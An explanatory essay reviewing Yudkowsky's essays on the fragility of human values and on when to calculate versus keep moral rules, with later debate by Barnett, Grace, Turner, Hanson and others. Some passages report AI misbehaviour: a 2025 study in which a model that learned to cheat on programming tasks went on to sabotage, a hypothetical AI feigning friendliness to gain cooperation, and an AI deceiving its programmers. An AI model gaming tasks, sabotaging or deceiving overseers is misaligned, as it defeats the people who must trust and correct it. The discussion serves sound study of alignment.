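New technology makes the problem harder because it creates cases that people have not yet judged. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether doctors may switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose case divided the country. Even a perfect concept of a human smile would make a poor goal. An AI built to produce as many smiles as possible would please people while it was weak, but would wire their faces into permanent grins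 once it had the power to do so. In 2004 Hibbard added that human expressions of agreement should help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would see the difference between a smiley and a face, but it might not care, just as the pebble-sorters' AI would know that 8 is not prime but might not care. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* makes the related complaint that most people would call a person insane for proposing to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring them to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine, so it seems odd to call a machine with the same plan superintelligent. But a machine can be skilled at reaching an insane goal, and that skill is what makes it dangerous.

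Yudkowsky's enormous numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because no learner picks a concept at random from all those that fit its examples. A machine with an inductive bias like a human's might need few examples. In 2008, it was an open question whether anyone could build such a machine.

### What language models changed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that events had partly answered it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, even when they worded their requests badly. He thought MIRI's researchers should therefore expect aligning AI with human values to be easier than they had believed.

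According to Barnett, the usual reply is that MIRI never doubted that an AI could understand human values. The difficulty was making it care about them, and GPT-4's good answers do not show that it cares. Barnett agreed with both points but thought they did not address his argument. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or keep silent, but GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good or bad, about as reliably as an average person. People could soon use a system like this as the written standard of value that an AI needs as its goal, and MIRI had described producing such a standard as a hard problem in its own right.

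He had good evidence for this. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value is a reason to have AIs learn values rather than to program them in by hand, and that it is little evidence of how hard alignment is.

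Barnett seems right about the history, but it is less clear that a judge as good as an average person would make a safe goal. GPT-4 did well on questions that people thought to ask, whereas an AI trying to get the highest possible score would look for outcomes that the judge overrates, as with the hydrogen atoms. Barnett anticipated a demand for something better than human judgment and thought it unfair, because Yudkowsky's early examples asked only for judgments that an ordinary person would make. That is a fair answer to someone defending the old essays, but an engineer choosing a goal for a powerful machine would still have to worry about outcomes the judge overrates.

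### Minds without sympathy or boredom

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that an intelligent mind would by itself fill the gaps that examples leave. He distinguishes empathy, which is predicting another mind by putting one's own brain into a similar state, from sympathy, which is hurting when someone else hurts. He guesses that sympathy began as a way of caring for relatives and then spread to allies, because someone who winces at a friend's pain will avoid causing it and so keep more friends. Human brains already predicted one another by imitation, so sympathy required only a small further change.

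An AI would not need to take the first step, because it could model a person as it models anything else. As Yudkowsky puts it, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." An AI that wanted only paperclips and was still too weak to ignore people might learn to smile at them because that made them more helpful. His evolutionary story is speculative, but his conclusion requires only that it be possible to predict someone's pain without caring about it. However, he was describing agents that programmers write from scratch. A system that learns by imitating human writing starts much closer to human beings and might pick up something like sympathy.

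Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, which Bensinger left out of the ebook, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of things whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. The sharpest disagreement has been over boredom. Some readers objected that any capable agent would develop it, since an agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better ways to reach its goals.

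Yudkowsky's answer relies on the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A diner who wants only the tastiest meals should try a number of dishes at first, then order the favourite every night once another experiment is unlikely to turn up anything better. A human diner would get tired of that dish. An efficient agent would have a use for exploration, but it would not need the human desire for novelty for its own sake. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gave an evolved alien species a medium probability of having something like human boredom and a paperclip maximizer a low one. On those estimates, biological evolution might produce this value more than once.

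### What one omission costs

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. If the best experience it can find is worth 100 points an hour and the next best is worth 99, it would lose points by switching. Repetition does not bother it, so it replays the same experience forever. A human observer might also give the first hour 100 points, but would see almost no value in the millionth.

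Yudkowsky offers two more cases. A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but does not care whether anything real lies behind them, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A mind that makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience might fill the universe with machines that nobody is there to enjoy, though he says he does not know whether this is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission would be.

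Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that such a future might be good in its own alien way. He would welcome a civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he argues that the wish for variety, consciousness and discovery is itself a human value, and if nothing in the future wants those things, nothing will work to bring them about.

The researcher Katja Grace doubted in 2019 that a slightly wrong description of a good future would usually lead to a worthless future. She also pointed out that people might have time to correct the error. If AI systems become a large part of the world without suddenly taking it over, the outcome depends on whether people fix the systems' faults faster than the systems gain influence.

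Alex Turner, an AI researcher, thought the debate that followed had mixed up several questions. In his review of it, he treated fragility as how much worse the outcome gets when an agent's goal changes by a certain amount. This depends on the kind of change and on how the agent uses its goal. An AI that searches for the very best outcome is more dangerous than one that picks at random among fairly good ones. Turner also noted that Yudkowsky's thesis, that a good future needs something to steer it towards human values, does not mention AI. Concluding that the future would otherwise be worthless takes a further step, such as assuming that a good world needs resources and that most other goals would use them up.

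Turner mentions a mathematical result that helps clarify what "slightly wrong" can mean. If an AI's score for every outcome is within 1 point of ours, an outcome that we rate at 10 gets at least 9 from the AI. The AI chooses the outcome it scores highest, so its choice also gets at least 9 from the AI and therefore at least 8 from us. In general, if the AI's scores are never off by more than some amount, we lose at most twice that amount, so small errors of this kind do little harm. Leaving out boredom is a small change to a list of values, but it makes the score for one outcome, the endless repetition, wrong by nearly its whole value. A machine that looks for the highest score will find that outcome. Grace and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they have different kinds of small error in mind.

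How much value a small error destroys also depends on how the parts of value combine. If ten equal parts add up, losing one leaves 90% of the value, but if they multiply, losing one leaves nothing. The philosopher William MacAskill defends something close to the second view in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), comparing the value of a future to a product of several factors. If ten factors are each at 80% of their best level, the product is about 11% of the maximum. A rich and peaceful society could then fall far short of what was possible by getting one large question wrong, such as how to treat digital minds. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that some parts multiply, but do not show that most do. Hardly anyone, for example, would value a universe without consciousness, however good it was in other ways.

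Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, pointed out that the theoretical reasons for expecting fragility apply between two humans as well as between a human and a machine, which Yudkowsky's supporters may not like. If two people's values would still differ slightly after full reflection, a future optimized intensely for one of them might be nearly worthless to the other. Avoiding this conclusion requires assuming that human values are especially close together or that nobody will optimize so hard. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on people's values largely converging, and Muehlhauser could find no argument that they would.

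### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to these ideas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They reuse the pebble-sorters' concern in an analogy about homes that contain a "correct" number of stones, meaning a large prime. They claim that most powerful AIs would be as unlikely to choose a future full of happy, free people as most alien species would be to choose such homes.

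In their 2025 argument, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not reliably give an AI the desires its developers intend, and they put less weight on how hard human values are to describe. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost none. An AI trained to be obedient might similarly prefer some substitute for obedience once it could make one. This argument largely avoids Barnett's objection, because a perfect description of human values would not help if training failed to make the AI share them.

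Robin Hanson, who had told Yudkowsky in 2009 that he disagreed with *Value is Fragile*, answered the new book on the day it came out with *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He objects that the argument applies to any descendants whom selection or training has changed. He reasons that if nobody can predict what changed minds will want, and if joy is very rare among possible minds, then our own distant descendants will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker. Some people told him that AI is different because it will change faster or because human desires are less pliable. Hanson replied that culture also changes values quickly. He doubts that joy is rare, that an AI's training is no guide to what it will later want, and that people can influence AIs only at the start.

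A commenter defended the book by comparing values to an engine. Most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to the blueprint will ruin it, but a knowledgeable designer can still improve it. This is a good answer for deliberate improvements, but it does not cover cultural drift, which nobody designs. Yudkowsky's point about upbringing may provide a better reply. Human children in any culture inherit most of the machinery that makes people care about one another, so their values have less room to drift than an AI's. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think DNA matters far more than culture, and he gives culture more weight.

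In November 2025 Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complained that the book's story is very hard to test before the predicted disaster. They wanted more weight given to the behaviour of existing AI systems.

A LessWrong writer argued in 2026 that people can now convey both their intentions and their values to a computer, which had been impossible ten years earlier. A language model learns what "happiness" means from the many ways people use the word, and developers then train it on examples of good behaviour or on written principles. In one early comparison, people preferred the answers of a small model with such training to those of a plain model a hundred times its size. If the writer is right, human writing supplies much of the inductive bias that Hibbard's machine lacked, and the second premise is much weaker than it looked in 2008. The writer did not think that alignment was solved,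 because users can still trick models into misbehaving and models sometimes misbehave without being tricked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to commit sabotage in other settings. Its values had generalized, but not in the direction its developers wanted. This fits the old reply to Barnett, since a model can presumably explain what is wrong with sabotage and still commit it. But when the researchers told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour did not develop, which counts against the view that training has no dependable effect on what a model does.

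## When to calculate and when to keep a rule

Part W moves from the goals of machines to the decisions of people. A person often has a feeling about what is right and can also estimate how much good each option would do. The eleven essays are about which to follow when the two conflict. Bensinger considered this the book's most important topic. The early essays favour calculating. This doesn't require caring about only one thing, since the number assigned to an outcome can reflect many values. Later essays defend rules against murder, lying and seizing power, and tell readers to keep them even when their calculations seem to show that breaking them would do more good.

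### Birds, refugees and a second child

*Scope Insensitivity*, which Yudkowsky first posted in 2007, begins with a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundred times as many birds raised the sum by only a tenth. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay based on how that image makes them feel. Another is that they pay enough to feel they have done their duty, and that amount depends on their finances rather than the number of birds.

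Studies of risks to human lives have found similar results. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only from $3.78 to $15.23.

The bird study is weaker evidence than it looks. Exxon paid for it after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when the company had an interest in discrediting surveys of this kind. Also, people who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds are not committed to paying $8,000 for 200,000, because they have other uses for their money and each further dollar is harder to spare. But the essay also reports that people gave much more support to a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees in a camp of 11,000 than to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000, and a limited budget cannot explain that difference. And a donor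 who has already set aside $100 for charity only has to decide where it will do the most good.

In *One Life Against the World*, Yudkowsky argues that someone who has just pulled a child off the train tracks cannot ignore a second child on the grounds that saving one life was already an unimaginably good deed. He applies this to a philanthropist choosing whether to spend $10 million on a disease that afflicts a hundred people or on one that kills 10,000, with the same chance of a cure. He thinks the duty to save the larger number is as strong as the duty to save anyone at all.

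### The Allais paradox

Arithmetic also has to deal with risk. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that most people make in a way decision theory forbids. Yudkowsky changes the sums in *The Allais Paradox* to make the calculation easier:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |
| Second choice | 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |

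Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. But the second choice is just a 34% chance of facing the first. Let a, b and z be the numbers that a person's utility function gives to winning $24,000, $27,000 and nothing. Taking the certain $24,000 means that

a > (33/34)b + (1/34)z.

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66z gives

0.34a + 0.66z > 0.33b + 0.67z,

so the same person should take A in the second choice too. No utility function fits the common pair of answers. It makes no difference how little an extra $3,000 matters to someone who already has $24,000.

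Allais thought the theory was wrong, but Yudkowsky thinks the people are, and he describes how he could take their money with a bet. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05 he looks at a switch. If it is set to A, he pays $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at A. Before noon, A gives the player a 34% chance of $24,000 and B gives a 33% chance of $27,000. The player prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch. If the game continues, A now gives a certain $24,000, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

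Several readers defended the common answers. Someone who chooses the certain $24,000 and does not receive it knows they were cheated, whereas someone who loses the gamble cannot tell bad luck from loaded dice. A person can also make plans around money that is certain to arrive. These advantages are real, but they change the options. If being sure of the money is worth something in itself, then winning $24,000 in the second choice is a different outcome from receiving it in the first, and the two answers no longer conflict. One reader proposed removing the suspicion of cheating by running the experiment in a regulated casino, with a choice between $55 in cash and a bet with an 18/19 chance of paying $60. Another predicted that the paradox would then disappear.

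An example from Yudkowsky's *Zut Allais!* (2008) is harder to explain this way. People usually prefer a certain $400 to a gamble with an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $300. But if they first imagine being $500 richer and then have to choose between a certain loss of $100 and a 20% chance of losing $200, they usually gamble. Both choices offer the same final sums with the same probabilities, and both include a certain option.

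Other readers objected that each choice happens only once, so nobody can keep collecting pennies. That is true of this bet, but people face many one-time gambles over a lifetime, and a policy of maximizing expected utility works well across them.

One can also reasonably doubt that losing money is a reason to become consistent. The player paid each penny willingly, just as the man who kept swapping cars paid for changes he wanted. But the changes in this bet give the player nothing to enjoy. The switch ends up where it started, and the player would surely have preferred the same position with two more pennies. They could have kept the money by foreseeing the second offer and refusing the first. That wouldn't solve the deeper problem that the player disagrees with their own earlier plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. To carry out the plan, they would have to bind themselves before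 noon.

### Lives, hiccups and dust specks

*Feeling Moral* compares two options by the average number of lives they save. One saves 400 people for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody, for an average of 450. Most people choose the certain 400. But if someone describes the same options as 100 certain deaths, or a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do, most people choose the gamble. Yudkowsky advises people to "shut up and multiply", which here means choosing the gamble under either description because it saves more lives on average.

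The reversal shows that wording sways people, but not which option is better. "Something to Protect" gives a reason for the gamble, according to *The penultimate book of rationality*, a blogger's summary of Book V. Suppose your daughter is among the 500 and you do not know which 400 the safe option would save. The safe option gives her an 80% chance of living and the gamble gives her 90%. All 500 people face the same odds, so all of them would want you to gamble. The essay's larger point is that people abandon comfortable habits of thought only when something matters more to them than being rational.

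One reader tested the principle with a choice between saving 4 lives for certain and a 0.00000009% chance of saving 5 billion. The gamble again saves more lives on average (4.5) and gives each person a slightly better chance of being saved, but it would almost certainly save no one. The reader said Yudkowsky had persuaded him to take the gamble, and wondered whether Yudkowsky would take it himself.

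The ebook essay is a cut version of "Circular Altruism", a much more provocative post from January 2008. There, Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to suffer 50 years of torture or for a googolplex of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Most readers preferred the specks, many of them proudly, but Yudkowsky preferred the torture.

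Yudkowsky argued in small steps for choosing the torture over the dust specks. One person tortured for 50 years is surely better than a googol people tortured for 50 years minus a second. That is better than a googol times as many people suffering very slightly less. A googolplex is large enough to allow a vast number of such steps, eventually reaching dust specks. Anyone who accepts every step and still prefers the specks is going in a circle, like a driver who travels from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose.

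The ebook replaces the torture with an attack by "sadistic mutant sharks" and the specks with hiccups, and leaves out the steps. It says that anyone who gives hiccups any negative value must, to be coherent, accept that enough of them would be as bad as the attack. This is incorrect. Suppose the first hiccup counts as 1 unit of harm, the second as a half, the third as a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so an attack that counts as 3 is always worse, and the utility function is consistent. But the thousandth person's hiccup hardly counts, even though it is just as unpleasant as the first person's. Accepting such a function is uncomfortable because it has to reject one of the steps the ebook omits.

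Some readers rejected the question, saying that human moral feelings did not develop to handle such numbers, and distrusted any answer that seemed obvious, including Yudkowsky's. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky reports a related objection from Paul Gowder, who argued that the preference for specks and the principle that harms add up both depend on intuition, so it is unclear why one should overrule the other. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can do without intuitions, but thinks that people who correct theirs for known errors, such as ignoring numbers, end up with something close to utilitarianism. His argument is persuasive for the choice between 400 lives and 500, where rewording the question changes people's answers, but less persuasive for the specks, because many people still prefer them after following every step.

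### Rules for a mind that deceives itself

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, written nine months after "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky considers errors in moral calculation that favour the person calculating. Throughout history, revolutionaries have believed they were morally better than the rulers they overthrew, then abused power themselves. He suggests this tendency evolved because ancestors who sincerely believed they should rule for everybody's good, and then exploited the position, left more descendants. Those descendants would find seemingly good reasons to seize power whether or not it would help anyone else.

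Suppose that seizing power would really benefit the group in one case out of 1,000. A would-be leader recognizes that case but also wrongly sees a benefit in a tenth of the others. Seizing power is then right in only one of the about 101 cases where it looks right, so the leader does better with a rule against seizing power for the good of the tribe, even when it *would* be good for the tribe. Yudkowsky words the rule this way because people who see a benefit in seizing power always think the benefit is real.

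*Ethical Injunctions* adds a second reason to keep a rule, because some acts occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the person never considered. People had urged Yudkowsky to win supporters by lying about the intelligence explosion, in which an AI would rapidly make itself more intelligent. He replied that a liar has to tell further lies to protect the first, and that those who recommended lying never mentioned this risk or the possibility that their own judgment was corrupt. He applies the same reasoning to self-deception, where a person who no longer knows the truth cannot estimate how much harm the false belief might do.

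Yudkowsky objects to including these dangers in the calculation and robbing the bank if the answer still favours it, because the same untrustworthy brain would be making the correction. He also notices that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules, while he has had to make his own stricter than those he grew up with.

But Yudkowsky does not treat the rules as absolute. His example is the sabotage of a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme in the Second World War. A watchman found the saboteurs on board and let them stay because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, thought of warning him but only shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky's sample rule forbids murdering an innocent person who has helped you, yet he cannot bring himself to condemn what Haukelid did.

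### Whether the two halves agree

In theory, the ends do justify the means. Yudkowsky supports the rules because he expects people who keep them to do more good, so their expected consequences still justify them. Readers of the 2008 version of *Ends Don't Justify Means* compared this to the philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, in which ordinary people mostly live by simple rules and only an imaginary "archangel", free of human failings, calculates every case.

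Yudkowsky gives no general test for which decisions to calculate, but his examples suggest that it depends on whether the person deciding has a stake in the answer and whether others can check the reasoning. Nobody choosing between two medical programmes gains by miscounting the patients, and anyone can check the sum. Somebody deciding whether to steal for a good cause has an interest in the answer and usually has to keep the reasoning secret. A charity director tempted to exaggerate is a harder case because many lives may depend on the money, but on Yudkowsky's account the director should still tell the truth. One reader found it suspicious that the limits Yudkowsky placed on himself matched society's existing laws and customs so closely.

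Kevin Lacker defends moral feelings on different grounds in his *Book Review of 'Rationality'*. If you estimate that cheating on a test is worth it but your gut feeling is against it, the feeling may combine many pieces of information that you cannot put into words. It could be more accurate than a calculation based on the few factors you can name. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in his essays on rules, where he advises against cheating even when nobody can say what will go wrong. But he trusts a fixed rule because it does not change under temptation, whereas a gut feeling might. Lacker's argument would also support some feelings that Yudkowsky wants to overrule, such as the preference for a sure $24,000.

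"When (Not) to Use Probabilities" concedes that people often do better with an unspoken judgment, like the one they use to catch a ball, than with an invented probability. Some people had put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world at one in a million. Yudkowsky thinks a number made up like this only lends authority to a guess. The essays that recommend multiplying mostly supply the probabilities, which people seldom have when they make real decisions.

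"Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality", the last essay in Part W, imagines a being that predicts your choices perfectly and offers you two boxes. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1 million only if the being has predicted that you will take just the closed box. Many decision theorists would take both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always gives $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box and collect the million. He argues that if a method of reasoning keeps losing, people should change the method rather than complain that rationality leaves them worse off.

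### Why a finished AI would be exempt

Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher asking whether you would push one innocent person in front of a train to save five. He would answer that no human could be certain enough of the facts, but that an AI without the human tendency to be corrupted by power would be right to push. He admits that this answer partly dodges the question for a human, but he means it seriously for a Friendly AI. Corruption by power, he argues, is a product of human evolution and would not appear in a well-designed AI.

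Yudkowsky wants a different rule for an AI that is still under development. If it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right, it should shut itself down at once, without reconsidering, because that decision is strong evidence that the programmers got its goals wrong. He did not know how to build this rule into an AI that could rewrite its own code.

Several readers doubted the exemption for AIs. One pointed out that corruptible humans would write and check the AI's code. Another suspected that competition could favour power-seeking among AIs, as it had among people. A system trained on human writing might pick up the habit of finding good reasons to take power, just as it might pick up something like sympathy, so the human case for rules may apply to it too.

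### Effective altruism and the fall of FTX

*Scope Insensitivity* ends with advice for anyone who wants to be an "effective altruist". A few years later, that phrase became the name of a movement that tries to find out which uses of time and money do the most good. Miller, who recommended the ebook to its members, reasoned that many donors could get the same warm feeling from mosquito nets for poor children as from an imaginary Society for Curing Rare Diseases in Cute Puppies. He added that insensitivity to numbers most harms charities that try to save all of humanity, such as Yudkowsky's own.

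The essays on rules became more prominent in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid evidence of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors. Within days, several widely read posts on the movement's forum linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means*. One of them, Evan Hubinger's *We must be very clear* (2022), argues that fraud is unacceptable even for someone who believes it will help others. Hubinger's reasons are that a public promise never to commit fraud makes people easier to trust, and that the damage to the movement's reputation and donations probably outweighed anything the fraud could have achieved. This is a utilitarian argument for a rule, though it relies more on trust between people than on the corruption of one person's judgment.

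Some critics replied that anyone who judges acts by their results must sometimes let the end justify the means, and that denying this after the FTX scandal was unconvincing. Yudkowsky had already answered in 2008 that a rule against such reasoning can itself be justified by its results. But this answer is of limited use unless people accept the rule before they are tempted. These essays had been online for fourteen years when FTX collapsed, and citing them afterwards is no evidence that they restrain anyone.

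People who accept such rules also disagree about what they forbid. In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a dispute among people worried about AI. Some think it is wrong to help even the most careful company build a technology that might end the world. Others worry about mass campaigns against AI, which could attract violent supporters. To find a principle that settles both cases, Alexander first asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. That test forbids assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. He then allows an exception where others already break the norm and keeping it would mean certain defeat. This lets Ukraine keep its army and still forbids him to mislead his readers for a good charity. He tentatively concludes that neither side in the AI dispute is breaking a rule, but he notices that similar reasoning might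 excuse someone who becomes a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others.
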